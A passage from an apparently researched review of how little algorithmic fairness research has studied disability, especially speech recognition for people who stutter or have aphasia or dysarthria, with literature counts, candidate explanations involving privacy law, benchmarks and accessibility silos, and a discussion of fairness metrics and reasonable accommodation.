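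Lenders and Oloo covered far more papers. They searched two general databases, Web of Science and the legal collection HeinOnline, and the FAccT and AIES proceedings for work on algorithmic fairness in computer science and law. They kept 1,570 of the 6,027 results. Only 8 papers focused on disability and 10 on speech recognition, and Lenders and Oloo do not say whether any paper was in both groups.

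They labelled papers from titles and abstracts, so they would have missed a disability analysis that appeared only in the body of a paper. Their search terms were variations on phrases such as "algorithmic fairness" and "discrimination in AI". They dropped "bias in Machine Learning" because "bias" also has a mathematical meaning and brought in too many papers. They acknowledge that they did not search for "speech recognition". A speech engineering paper that reports high error rates for people with dysarthria, but doesn't use fairness terms, would not appear in their results.

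Eight of the 1,570 papers, about 0.5%, focused on disability, but this percentage makes disability look more neglected, compared with other groups, than it was. Lenders and Oloo recorded a demographic focus only if a paper concentrated on a particular group, and most did not. The share that did was about 10% in 2023 and 2–6% in 2017–2019. If it had been 10% throughout, about 157 papers would have focused on some group, 5% of them on disability. Since the share was lower in earlier years, the true figure is probably higher. Most fairness papers discuss groups in the abstract, and those that focus on one usually focus on race or gender.

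In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) read the abstract, introduction and closing sections of 526 papers from 2018 to 2021, all from FAccT and AIES, and noted which groups each paper named as harmed. About 40% of the papers mentioned no effect on individuals or groups. Where papers did name groups, race and gender came up far more often than anything else. Simson and colleagues, who cite this work, say race or gender came up roughly ten times as often as disability. This is a count of mentions, so a paper that names disability once in a list counts as much as one about disabled people.

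| Count | Papers | Period | What it measures | Disability | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simson and colleagues, main study | 142 | 2014 to June 2021 | Attributes used in experiments on tables | 0 of 233 experiments | Excluded by design |
| Simson and colleagues, later check | FAccT and ICML papers with "fair" in the title | 2023 | Attributes used in experiments on any data | Isolated experiments | Not reported |
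| Lenders and Oloo | 1,570 | About 15 years, to 2023 | Main focus, from title and abstract | 8 papers | 10 papers on speech recognition |
| Birhane and colleagues | 526 | 2018 to 2021 | Groups that papers name as harmed | About a tenth as often as race or gender | Not reported |

These counts support the view that fairness research has paid little attention to disability. But none of them separates speech impairments from other disabilities, and all of them stop before *Careless Whisper* appeared. Finding out whether fairness venues have ignored speech impairments therefore requires a search for papers on the subject.

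### What FAccT and AIES have published

*Careless Whisper* and the paper in which Simson and colleagues complain of neglect both appeared at ACM FAccT in June 2024, and the conference's *List of accepted papers* for that year includes both. Simson and colleagues could hardly have taken account of *Careless Whisper*, but it made their sentence out of date almost as soon as they published it.

| Year | Venue | Paper | Place of impaired speech in it |
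|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FAccT | Buyl and colleagues, on hiring | One example among several disabilities |
| 2023 | FAccT | *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets* | One kind of diversity among several |
| 2024 | FAccT | *Careless Whisper* | Compares speakers with aphasia and controls |
| 2025 | FAccT | *Our Collective Voices* | About a corpus of stuttered Mandarin |
| 2025 | AIES | Li and colleagues, on data governance | About people who stutter in China and the United States |
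| 2026 | FAccT | Mei and colleagues, the audit of six services | Compares speakers with aphasia and controls |
| 2026 | FAccT | *Cripping AI* | Largely about people who stutter |

The list may miss papers that discuss impaired speech without saying so in their titles, but it still shows a change. The papers from 2022 and 2023 discuss speech impairments only briefly, while the five from 2024 onwards depend on speakers who have them.

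Five papers are few for conferences of this size. FAccT accepted about 200 full papers in 2025, according to its *List of accepted papers*, and judging by the titles, only *Our Collective Voices* was about impaired speech. About a dozen titles contain "gender", counting "transgender" and "gendered". Three others refer to disabled people or neurodivergence, though one of these is for a survey that also covers transgender and nonbinary people.

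ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026) reports a record 985 submissions, up from 812. If FAccT accepted about a quarter, as it seems to have done in 2025, the two 2026 papers on impaired speech made up less than 1% of the programme.

Impaired speech has had a fair share of the very few papers on speech technology. The 2025 programme also had a paper on speech technologies for Australian Aboriginal English and one on accent bias in synthetic voices, and the 2024 programme had a study of how speech recognition researchers misunderstand accents. Lenders and Oloo found ten speech recognition papers among 1,570, which is further evidence that fairness researchers have written little about speech recognition for anybody.

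A better reason to doubt that the subject has gained traction is that the five recent papers come largely from two groups. The same five people wrote *Careless Whisper* and the aphasia audit, and two of them, Anna Seo Gyeong Choi and Allison Koenecke, had also worked on *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets*. Jingjin Li and Shaomei Wu of AImpower.org co-wrote both 2025 papers, and most of the people who wrote *Cripping AI* work there too. If the subject had gained traction, it would also attract people from outside these two groups, and there is little sign of that at FAccT or AIES so far.

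The five papers also leave out some of the speakers whom recognisers serve worst. None focuses on dysarthria or on dysphonia, which was the subject of one of the two studies that Simson and colleagues used to illustrate their complaint. For these conditions, the complaint seems as justified now as it was in 2024.

### Where else the work appears

Most studies of recognition errors on impaired speech appear at speech technology or human-computer interaction conferences, or in clinical journals. Google presented its work on personal models at Interspeech, and the Speech Accessibility Project's 2025 challenge was named after that conference.

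Lea and colleagues at Apple published their 2023 study of people who stutter at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. The study measured how often a voice assistant cuts off people who stutter compared with everyone else, which is a standard fairness question. The paper's keywords include "accessibility" and "stuttering" but not "fairness" or "bias". Tang and colleagues published their guidelines for labelling stuttered speech at the same conference in 2026. Part of the apparent neglect therefore comes from where researchers send their papers and what they call the subject.

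Some researchers connected impaired speech with fairness early on. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019), a research roadmap by Guo, Kamar and colleagues, warned that speech recognition may not work correctly for people with atypical speech. It listed people with dysarthria or deaf accents, very old people and users of speech-generating devices as groups at risk, and noted that developers could train personal models for some of them. The roadmap was published in 2020 in the newsletter of ACM's special interest group on accessible computing. Simson and colleagues present it as the kind of ambitious plan fairness research needs, so they knew the warning had been available for years.

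The researchers behind the fairness papers also meet at CHI. In *Speech AI for All*, Wu, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) proposed a workshop there to bring together speech engineers, disability scholars, speech therapists, lawyers and people with "speech diversities". The organisers included Koenecke, Li and Wu from the two groups behind the FAccT and AIES papers, Colin Lea of Apple, and Nan Bernstein Ratner, who helped build FluencyBank's collection of adults who stutter. The proposal's first keyword was "AI FATE", short for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. Wenzel, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Speech AI for All*, followed it with a second CHI workshop on how to measure speech AI systems. The field's most active fairness researchers have thus built their community at CHI, which is not mainly a fairness conference.

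This may not matter much for the speakers themselves, because the engineers who could fix a recogniser probably read Interspeech papers more than FAccT papers. It would matter more if research outside fairness venues mostly overlooked harm and bias, and a large review of work on stuttered speech suggests that it does.

### What 228 papers on stuttered speech study

Toyin and colleagues reviewed research on software for stuttered speech, then surveyed the people it is meant to help. They searched Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, for open-access work from 2010 to October 2025, using words such as "stuttering", "disfluency", "detection" and "machine learning". They found 680 papers, removed those that were mainly clinical, neurological or behavioural, read 234 in full and kept 228.

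Papers on stuttered speech are scattered across many venues. The team considered limiting the review by venue, for instance to the major speech conferences, but this would have excluded more than 70% of the eligible papers. Most of this research is therefore missing from the leading speech conferences too, so its absence from fairness venues looks less like a failing specific to them.

Most of the research is about identifying stutters rather than making speech recognition work for people who stutter. Of the 228 papers, 170, or about three quarters, cover software that labels repetitions, blocks and other events in a recording, and 96 cover nothing else. Such software might help a therapist, but it doesn't help a phone recognize what its owner says.

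Few of the 228 papers dealt with ethics. Toyin and colleagues put those that did in a broader "research-focused" category, together with literature surveys, tests of methods and similar work. Ethics made up about 12% of that category and privacy about 4%, which they say was two papers. This implies that the category held about 50 papers and that about six dealt with ethics, under 3% of the 228. The ethics papers included studies of bias and of what people who stutter think of the technology.

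The method probably lowered that figure. The search words did not include "bias", "fairness" or "accessibility", and the team excluded papers without a substantial machine-learning or speech technology component. Either choice could have left out an interview study about voice assistants. Even if the true number were three times as high, papers on ethics would still be fewer than a tenth of the total.

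Fewer than 20% of the papers reported working with stakeholders, by which the team means people who stutter and speech therapists.

| Stakeholders' role | Papers |
|---|---|
| Helping to collect or label data | 24 |
| Evaluating a system | 7 |
| Giving expert opinions | 3 |
| Taking part in clinical testing | 3 |
| Answering interviews or user studies | 2 |

These roles mostly come after somebody else has decided what to build. Collaboration has become more common in recent years, but most of the growth has been in data collection. Researchers may have consulted people without reporting it, so the 20% figure reflects what they reported as well as what they did.

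Other gaps make the work hard to reuse. The team counted 152 papers on English, 22 on German, 17 on Mandarin and no more than five on any other language. They could not tell which language 18 of the papers covered. Only 23 papers, about 10%, came with code, models or data that others could use.

### What users and therapists asked for

Toyin and colleagues compared the 228 papers with the survey answers of the 40 people who stutter and 30 speech therapists, to see whether researchers were working on what the two groups wanted.

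The clearest mismatch between what users want and what researchers build is in timing. Software can tell a user whether a short clip contains a stutter, or it can mark when each stutter happens in a longer recording. Among respondents with a clear preference, about 65% of people who stutter and 80% of therapists favoured the second kind. Researchers mostly build the first, typically for clips of three to five seconds. This isn't clear from paper titles, since only six of the 72 papers with "detection" in the title locate stutters in time.

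| Subject | What most papers do | What respondents wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying stutters | Label short clips that someone has already cut | Software that shows when and where stutters occur |
| Severity | Rarely measure it | Therapists wanted objective tracking; people who stutter wanted to follow it in daily life |
| Explanations | Report overall accuracy | Therapists wanted to know why software flags a passage |
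| Recordings | Increasingly use artificial stuttering | Most people who stutter were willing to donate real speech |

Some of these gaps are smaller than they look in the table. Both groups also saw value in software that only detects whether a stutter occurred, and they rated the more detailed kind only slightly higher on average. Artificial speech featured in 28% of the papers about data, so most of that work did not depend on it. The researchers and the people who stutter both mostly favour transcripts of the intended words.

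About 63% of therapists were open to adopting AI tools, and the same share had strong concerns about accuracy, privacy or their own lack of technical knowledge. Only 20% thought their profession was ready for AI tools. Two-thirds gave collaboration with AI researchers the highest possible rating for importance, and they wanted it to begin when researchers choose the problem.

The team's recruitment probably tilted the answers towards therapy. Two speech therapists drafted the first questions, and they and their colleagues shared the survey through their professional networks and local communities. Respondents who stutter were therefore more likely than others who stutter to be in contact with a therapist, and they asked for exercises and self-monitoring as well as better voice assistants. Most were between 18 and 44 and rated their stutter as mild to moderate. People with severe stutters,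 whom recognisers cut off and misrecognise most often, might have ranked a recogniser that waits for them to finish much higher.

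## Why has fairness research been slow to take up disability?

No study appears to have isolated the reasons. Researchers have suggested at least seven, often in a sentence or two of a paper about something else. The counts cited for these reasons show which groups fairness researchers studied, but not why. The most likely reasons are that companies and universities leave disability to accessibility specialists, and that fairness research grew around a few famous cases about race and sex. Privacy law, the most obvious explanation, is less convincing because it also restricts data on race.

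Simson and colleagues suggest that fairness research may have been slow to take up disability because disability covers too wide a range of conditions, the ethics of the data are complicated, and researchers worry about oversimplifying. They call this explanation plausible but do not test it.

### Racial gaps in speech recognition as a test

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and her colleagues reported that commercial speech recognisers had higher word error rates for Black Americans than for white Americans. Studies of impaired speech used the same technology and measure, but the racial gap became a recognised fairness topic, while the gaps for people with speech impairments mostly did not. A factor that applies equally to both kinds of gap may have slowed work on both, but it cannot explain this difference.

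In *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, a review published at the AI ethics conference AIES, Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) found 44 papers on fairness, bias or equity in speech technology for speakers of African American English and similar varieties. They classed 31 as machine learning or language processing, 11 as human-computer interaction and 2 as linguistics. They consider 44 a small number. The review does not show that the 2020 study caused the later ones.

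Stuttered speech has a larger literature. Toyin and colleagues reviewed 228 papers on it, but only about six dealt with ethics. The two reviews are not strictly comparable, because Cunningham and colleagues searched for papers about fairness, so all 44 had to mention it, while Toyin and colleagues searched for technical terms. Still, the difference seems to depend less on how much researchers have studied each kind of speech than on whether they treated the errors as a question of fairness.

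### Benchmarks that leave disability out

Researchers who invent a method for making algorithms fairer usually test it on a few public datasets. If none of those datasets records disability, nobody will test the method on disabled people. Simson and colleagues found that three datasets, on American incomes, American defendants and German borrowers, account for 179 of the 280 dataset uses they examined, or 64%.

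If missing data were the reason, researchers would study disability when datasets recorded it. Three datasets did record disability or health, but they are a weak test because few researchers may have used them. Socioeconomic status is a better test. Simson and colleagues found that more datasets recorded it than disability, yet researchers seldom treated it as a protected attribute, so having the information is evidently not enough. They suggest researchers neglect it because people see wealth as earned and because many of the algorithms are built to predict income.

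The explanation is even weaker for speech, because a table of incomes contains no recordings. *Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022), a review of 164 papers, found that few studies had examined audio, images or text. Researchers who measured racial gaps in speech recognition therefore had to find recordings outside the standard benchmarks. Researchers interested in dysarthria could have done the same with TORGO, which had been public for years.

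*Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the lack of speech data from people with dysarthria among the causes of AI bias. This shortage of training data helps explain why recognisers fail for these speakers, but not why fairness researchers rarely measured the failure, since testing a recogniser takes far fewer recordings than training one.

### Data-protection law

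The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), these include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age or gender. A recording labelled "stroke" or "dysarthria" contains information about the speaker's health.

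The ban has exceptions for explicit consent, which contributors to speech collections give, and for some research in the public interest. *An Analysis of European Data and AI Regulations for Automotive Organizations* (2024) notes that authorities usually deny the research exception to private companies, even though the GDPR's preamble extends it to privately funded research.

American law restricts a narrower set of people. The Americans with Disabilities Act limits the questions employers may ask about disability, particularly before a job offer. Hiring records therefore seldom include disability, which makes it hard to check whether hiring software treats disabled applicants worse. The Act does not stop a university from inviting people who stutter to record themselves.

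If privacy law explained which groups researchers study, they would study gender and age the most and neglect race. In *No computation without representation*, Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara (2020) list 57 uses of a protected attribute in experiments from the 2019 FAccT and AIES conferences, though they describe the list as incomplete.

| Attribute | Special category under the GDPR? | Uses in 2019 experiments |
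|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Yes | 26 |
| Gender | No | 18 |
| Age | No | 10 |
| Everything else, including disability and religion | Yes for health and religion | 3 |

Race ranks first among the attributes that fairness research studies, although the GDPR protects it as strictly as health. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) confirms that ethnic origin counts as sensitive under both the GDPR and the EU's AI Act. The GDPR is therefore a weak explanation for the absence of disability from the datasets in the 2019 experiments. It is weaker still because most of those datasets are American, so the GDPR did not govern how they were collected.

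Laws can also create data, as the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act does by requiring lenders to report information that helps detect discrimination. One of the 2019 experiments used that information to study race, but Simson and colleagues point out that the Act does not cover religion. The difference between attributes may therefore come partly from what governments require organisations to record, as well as from what privacy law forbids.

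Privacy rules slow research down. StammerTalk's organisers needed nearly a year and much legal help before they could share their recordings abroad. But in Europe, the same article of the GDPR restricts collecting recordings labelled by race or disability. The law may well explain why there are fewer studies of both kinds, and it probably hinders disability research more because many people hide a diagnosis.

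### The AI Act's exception for detecting bias

Developers who are not allowed to record who is disabled cannot easily check whether their products fail disabled people. To address this, the European Commission proposed an exception in 2021, according to *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), a Dutch article on the conflict between equality law and privacy law. The AI Act as first adopted let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *It's complicated* (2025) notes that the exception covered no other systems. Software that screens job applicants is on the Act's high-risk list, but an ordinary dictation program would not normally be.

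The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026 and now in force, widened the exception to cover providers of other AI systems and models, and deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. The preamble's reason is that harmful bias can arise in those systems too. Europe's data-protection authorities had asked in January that such data still be used only when strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and the final text keeps that condition.

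Article 4a, which now contains the exception, sets several other conditions. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also control who has access to the data, not share them with other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

A company could probably meet the first of these conditions for severe dysarthria, since cloned voices have so far lost much of the impairment. But because the data must be deleted and not shared, the company could not use the exception to build a public collection or supply recordings to an outside auditor. It might find a large gap under Article 4a and fix it without anyone outside seeing the evidence.

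The article also states that it creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk group. Providers of high-risk systems will have such a duty from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from Slovenia's communications regulator. In late 2026, a company may therefore test a recogniser on disabled speakers under the exception, but the AI Act does not yet require it to.

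University researchers gain little from the change. The AI Act exempts systems built and used only for scientific research, but data-protection law still applies to the recordings, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Researchers must still rely on consent or the GDPR's research exception.

The GDPR itself may also change. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 EU governments agreed their position on a separate "data omnibus" that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls this "digital expropriation". The governments' position is not yet law.

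### Too many kinds of disability

Simson and colleagues describe disability as diverse, nuanced and changeable, which makes it hard to study with methods that compare a few fixed groups. For a computer program, blindness, depression and a stutter have little in common. This difficulty would explain why fairness researchers avoid "disability" as a single category, but they could still study a narrow condition with an obvious measure of error. Simson and colleagues give speech recognition as a case where disability can be treated more narrowly, yet they found little work on it in fairness venues.

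Speakers with the same diagnosis also differ a lot, as the wide range of error rates for aphasia and dysarthria shows. That is a good reason to report more than an average, but it does little to explain why the gap wasn't measured at all. Cunningham and colleagues say that African American English varies with region, age and gender, and warn that a model could serve some of its speakers better than others, yet researchers still compared the groups' averages.

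However, fairness results can be fragile because they depend on how researchers prepare the data. Simson and colleagues showed this with a dataset of a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, which is unrelated to disability. Nine papers had prepared the data in seven ways, choosing different versions, protected attributes or age limits. The team trained 13 models under each set-up and ranked them by accuracy and by fairness, measured as the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of correct positive predictions. The accuracy rankings agreed fairly well between set-ups, with an average correlation of 0.75. For fairness the average correlation was 0.04, so the model that looked fairest in one set-up could be among the least fair in another. An auditor deciding where "moderate" dysarthria ends and "severe" begins faces a similar choice.

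### Small groups

Differences between small groups are hard to measure reliably, and Simson and colleagues infer that this is partly why researchers drop or merge them, though they measured only how often it happens. Although race gets plenty of attention in fairness research, 53 of the 59 COMPAS papers kept only two racial groups, and all but one dropped Asian and Native American defendants, who are few in the data, or merged them into other groups.

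The size of the problem depends on how much the speakers vary and how large the gap is. If each group has n speakers and the error rates within the groups have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the margin of error for the gap between their averages is roughly

1.96 × √((s₁² + s₂²) / n)

Among speakers with Parkinson's disease in the Illinois data, the standard deviation was about 19 percentage points. If it is 5 points among typical speakers, a study with 20 people in each group has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and could easily miss a 6-point gap like the one the aphasia audit found for Rev AI. With 200 people in each group, the margin falls below 3 points. Eight speakers in each group would be enough to detect the gap for severe dysarthria, which is more than 46 points.

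Small numbers can therefore excuse missing mild impairments, but not severe ones. They matter most in general speech collections. A random sample of 1,000 Americans would include well over a hundred Black people but only about ten who stutter, so a racial gap can show up in data gathered for another purpose. Small numbers are one of the few explanations that distinguish disability from race, but they do not apply to researchers who recruit the people they want to study or who use an archive as large as AphasiaBank.

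### Fear of oversimplifying

Some scholars object to sorting people into disabled and non-disabled. Tang and colleagues want researchers to examine how AI practices make certain bodies and minds count as "disabled", rather than take that division as given. Simson and colleagues worry that such objections can backfire. If researchers agree that comparing the two groups oversimplifies disability, they may decide not to compare them and so miss the bias.

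Doubts about group comparisons are the hardest explanation to check, because a researcher who abandons a project over them publishes no paper. Critics have also objected that fairness researchers define race inconsistently, but studies of race continued. FAccT has accepted both kinds of work on impaired speech, publishing the aphasia audit and *Cripping AI* in the same year. Doubts about group comparisons could be justified even if they did not keep researchers away.

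### Filed under accessibility

Accessibility has its own conferences, job titles, guidelines and experts, and most of them existed before AI fairness did. A researcher who finds that a recogniser fails people with dysarthria can publish the finding there without calling it bias. Accessibility research also includes work on algorithmic harm to disabled people. *The Three Praxes Framework* (2026), a review of research on the social side of accessibility, describes a group of papers about disabled people's encounters with automated systems. One of these papers raises the concern that software that infers emotions may harm people whose expressions or ways of communicating differ from those in its data.

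The best evidence of how this division works comes from *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* (Moharana, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 25 people who build or check AI products at one large technology company. The paper does not name the company, but the researchers worked there, and five of the six list Google as their affiliation. Each interviewee spent an hour describing one to three projects, including moments when disability came up or could have. Seven of the 25 identified as disabled.

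The company's accessibility guidelines were old and detailed, and covered screens, buttons and features such as video captions. Its "responsible AI" guidelines were newer and more general, and a central team usually checked whether products followed them. A model that produces insults about disabled people, or a voice product that cannot recognize their speech, did not clearly fall under either set. Interviewees often could not tell which review should catch such a problem or which team should pay to fix it.

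The responsible-AI reviews concentrated on other groups. A safety analyst said disability "was never a focus area" in testing, although the team tested for gender, race and religion. A researcher who proposed adding disability to test plans said partner teams usually ignored the idea or crossed it off, sometimes blaming a lack of resources. Another team had compared its product's performance across gender, skin tone and age. When a different analyst asked whether it had done the same for disabled people, the team seemed confused by the question.

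In one account, a data scientist analysing speech recordings found that some were unintelligible. A co-worker said they probably came from people with speech disabilities. Nobody could confirm this and there was no plan for handling such recordings, so the data scientist left them out. If the co-worker was right, the analysis excluded the speakers with the most severe impairments and could not have revealed how badly the software served them. The team evidently treated the recordings as bad data rather than as a sign that the recogniser was failing. This may be another reason why errors on impaired speech go unnoticed, though one anecdote is not enough to establish how common this is.

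Interviewees also described practical obstacles that fit other explanations. One team aimed for 10% of its research participants to be disabled. In a study of 20 people, that means two disabled people, whatever their disabilities. Another interviewee wanted to study people who used assistive devices, but the approval process designed to protect them took so long that the team moved on to other work. In this case privacy safeguards did stop a study, although the company's own procedure caused the delay.

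The study was limited to one company and usually included one person from each team. The researchers chose the 25 interviewees from 81 volunteers, some of whom they had reached through accessibility mailing lists. People who volunteer for an interview about AI and disability may be more frustrated than their colleagues. The study also concerns product teams, and university researchers may choose their research topics differently.

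Even so, the explanation fits the comparison with race. Work on racial gaps in speech recognition had no separate field comparable to accessibility, so researchers who cared about those gaps had a stronger reason to present them as a fairness problem. If the explanation is right, work on impaired speech should also exist but appear outside fairness research, and much of it does. But this cannot fully explain the delay, since most of the 44 papers that Cunningham and colleagues found were also technical, and publishing in technical venues did not keep racial gaps out of fairness research.

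### Famous cases

Lenders and Oloo link the growth of research on several fairness topics to news stories. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and the number of papers on fairness in criminal risk assessment rose noticeably afterwards. Interest in fairness in hiring rose after reports in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that favoured men. The share of fairness papers about a specific area of life, such as health or employment, grew from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023.

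Famous cases can also give later researchers data and methods to reuse, but disability research had no equally famous example to copy. ProPublica's data became a standard benchmark, and six of the 26 uses of race that Kuhlman and colleagues listed for 2019 came from it. Three more came from the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of faces from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of errors by skin tone and gender in commercial face analysis. The 2020 study of speech recognition took a similar approach to *Gender Shades*, comparing several companies' products across racial groups.

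The timing fits, but Lenders and Oloo show only that research interest followed the news. Journalists may have investigated race because it was already a major public concern in the United States, and the same concern could have prompted the research.

If famous cases attract new researchers, *Careless Whisper*, the best-known study of AI failures on impaired speech, should have led new groups to take up the subject after June 2024. So far, later papers at FAccT and AIES have come mostly from the same researchers and from AImpower.org. Two and a half years may be too short to tell, and the paper's finding about hallucinated sentences may have drawn more attention to hallucination than to aphasia.

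Fairness researchers have given some attention to disability in hiring, which was already a well-known topic. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* appeared at FAccT in 2024, the same year as *Careless Whisper*. It compared a CV that mentioned disability in an award, a scholarship and a presentation with the same CV without those items. ChatGPT usually favored the CV without them, even though it listed fewer achievements. An earlier FAccT paper by Buyl and colleagues was also about disability in hiring. These papers are consistent with researchers extending familiar topics to new groups more readily than they start new topics, though two papers are too few to establish a pattern.

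Kuhlman and colleagues propose a different explanation for the field's narrow focus, based on who works in it. They report that in 2018, students in computer science programmes at PhD-granting North American universities were 77.7% male and 2.0% Black. Yet fairness researchers studied race and gender most, so a group's scarcity in computing does not stop others from studying it. The figures do not cover disabled people, for whom Kuhlman and colleagues' explanation may be stronger.

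### Religion

Religion is a useful second comparison because the law protects it at least as widely as disability, and fairness researchers have neglected it just as much. But religion is not a medical condition, companies do not handle it through accessibility departments, and its main categories are easy to list on a form. The variety of disabilities and the way companies organise accessibility work therefore cannot explain why fairness researchers have neglected religion.

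The other explanations could apply to both religion and disability. Religion is a special category under the GDPR, standard benchmarks leave it out, and religious minorities are often small. None of the famous cases was about religion. Simson and colleagues add that census data often leave out religion, and that some people may think research on race already covers it, since many religious communities share an ethnic background. They reject that argument because religious and ethnic discrimination can add to each other. The argument would not apply to disability anyway.

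In the interviews, the safety analyst who said that disability was never a focus listed religion among the groups the team did test for, which complicates the parallel. Neglect in research papers and in product testing may have different causes.

Fairness researchers have studied religion in some areas, too. Simson and colleagues cite several studies of anti-Muslim bias in language models, but research on decisions that deny Muslims jobs or loans is missing. A researcher can test a language model by writing prompts that mention Muslims, without collecting information about any real person. Likewise, the researchers in the CV experiment could write the CVs themselves. To test a speech recogniser on dysarthria, however, researchers need recordings of people who have it, and their consent. This need would explain why disability bias has appeared in fairness research on text sooner than in research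 on speech, but nobody seems to have tested that explanation.

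## What would fair treatment of these speakers require?

Most fairness researchers would compare error rates and ask developers to keep the differences between groups small. Disability law considers individuals and requires an employer or business to adjust its arrangements for a person who needs it. Scholars of disability justice object that a company can do both and still leave disabled people with a product or hiring process they would never have chosen. All of these approaches are hard to apply to speech recognition because impaired speech ranges from slight hoarseness to speech that even a spouse can't understand.

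### Equal error rates

In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018), Shari Trewin, an accessibility researcher at IBM, separates software that helps people communicate, such as speech recognition, from software that chooses between people. Dictation should work equally well for everyone. When software picks job applicants, fairness depends on who is shortlisted. An automated interview raises both issues if it transcribes the answers and then scores them.

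For accuracy, group fairness puts a limit on the gap. In slightly simplified notation from the survey by Lin and colleagues, the rule is

|R(g) − R(g′)| ≤ ε for every pair of groups g and g′

where R(g) is the average error for speakers in group g, and ε is the largest gap that somebody has decided to tolerate. Lin and colleagues write the rule for recordings with added noise or distortion, which can hurt one group more than another. It takes the same form for clean recordings.

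Suppose typical speakers get a WER of 2% and a regulator sets ε, the allowed gap, at 5 percentage points. Every other group then needs a WER of 7% or less. On TORGO's read sentences, AssemblyAI had a WER of 1.7% for mild dysarthria, 18.2% for moderate and 51.8% for severe. AssemblyAI would have to remove about six in ten errors for the moderate group and nearly nine in ten for the severe group. Training a general recogniser on hundreds of hours of impaired speech has only about halved the errors.

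The company could also pass by testing mostly people with mild dysarthria. Suppose it treats dysarthria as one group and recruits eighteen mild speakers, one moderate and one severe, each with the average WER for their level. The group's WER is then 5.0%, well within the limit. With TORGO's mix of two mild, two moderate and four severe speakers, it is 31%. The rule therefore means little unless it specifies the severity levels and the number of people tested at each. Trewin warns that testing every subgroup is impractical, since disabilities come in so many forms and degrees.

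The company could also meet the limit by making its system worse for everyone else, raising their WER to 46.8% while the WER for severe dysarthria stayed at 51.8%. Nobody wants that, which suggests that we care about more than the gap. A ceiling on each group's error rate would rule it out, but no ceiling low enough to be useful can be met today for the most severe speech.

One way around this is to measure the errors that a developer could have avoided. For the Dutch speaker with severe dysarthria, training on that person's own recordings cut the WER from over 70% to somewhat more than 23%. More than 40 points of that error were avoidable, even though nobody has shown that the speaker could get a WER of 7%. However, the speaker had to make the recordings.

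Lin and colleagues also mention counting a transcript as a success if its WER is below some threshold, then comparing success rates. This suits voice commands, which either work or don't. But the threshold matters as much as ε. Few recordings of severe dysarthria would pass if the transcript had to be perfect, while a lax enough threshold would pass most of the recordings.

### Shortlists and scores

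Fairness is also hard to measure in selection. Trewin imagines 1,000 job applicants, 50 of them disabled, and a shortlist of 20. Under statistical parity, a version of group fairness, the shortlist should include about one disabled person. That person could be a wheelchair user with a clear voice, even if the software rejected every applicant with a speech impairment. If ten of the 1,000 stuttered, the expected number on the shortlist under parity would be 0.2, so finding none there would not show whether the software was biased against them.

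Trewin gives two other reasons why group fairness is a poor fit for disability. Employers often don't know who is disabled, and the method can't accommodate genuine differences between groups. A stutter makes no difference to most jobs, but someone hiring a radio presenter might argue that it matters for that job.

Individual fairness avoids some of this by requiring similar people to get similar results. If two applicants answer in the same words and one has dysarthria, their scores should match. An auditor can check this with a set of test recordings, without knowing which real applicants are disabled. Deciding what counts as similar is difficult. Trewin warns that a similarity measure can itself be biased if it includes something disability affects, such as the time taken to finish a test. For speech, including the length of an answer would cause the same problem.

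A stricter standard, counterfactual fairness, requires the result to stay the same if only the speaker's group changed. Lin and colleagues point out that nobody can test this directly on speech, because a voice carries the words and the speaker's characteristics in one signal. Researchers convert the voice instead, but this also changes other features of the speech and leaves artefacts that may affect the recogniser. For dysarthria, the test would probably be too easy, because cloned voices have so far lost much of the impairment.

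Even perfect transcription doesn't guarantee a fair score. Lin and colleagues describe hiring software that estimates "hirability" partly from pauses and intonation, and sometimes advises candidates to speak more fluently. Employers already penalise disfluent speakers, so a more accurate model would reproduce that penalty more closely, and an auditor who checked only error rates would miss it.

### A duty to adjust

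The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities treats disability as the result of an impairment interacting with a barrier. A phone line that accepts only fluent speech is such a barrier. Countries that have joined the convention must ensure reasonable accommodation, meaning changes that a particular person needs and don't impose a disproportionate or undue burden. Refusing to make such a change counts as discrimination. The EU is a party to the convention, but the United States never ratified it after signing.

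In EU employment law, the duty comes from a directive adopted in 2000. Buyl, Cociancig and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process*, explain that it covers the whole hiring process. If an applicant can establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. That could help an applicant whose interview answers were garbled by speech recognition, if she can get the transcript.

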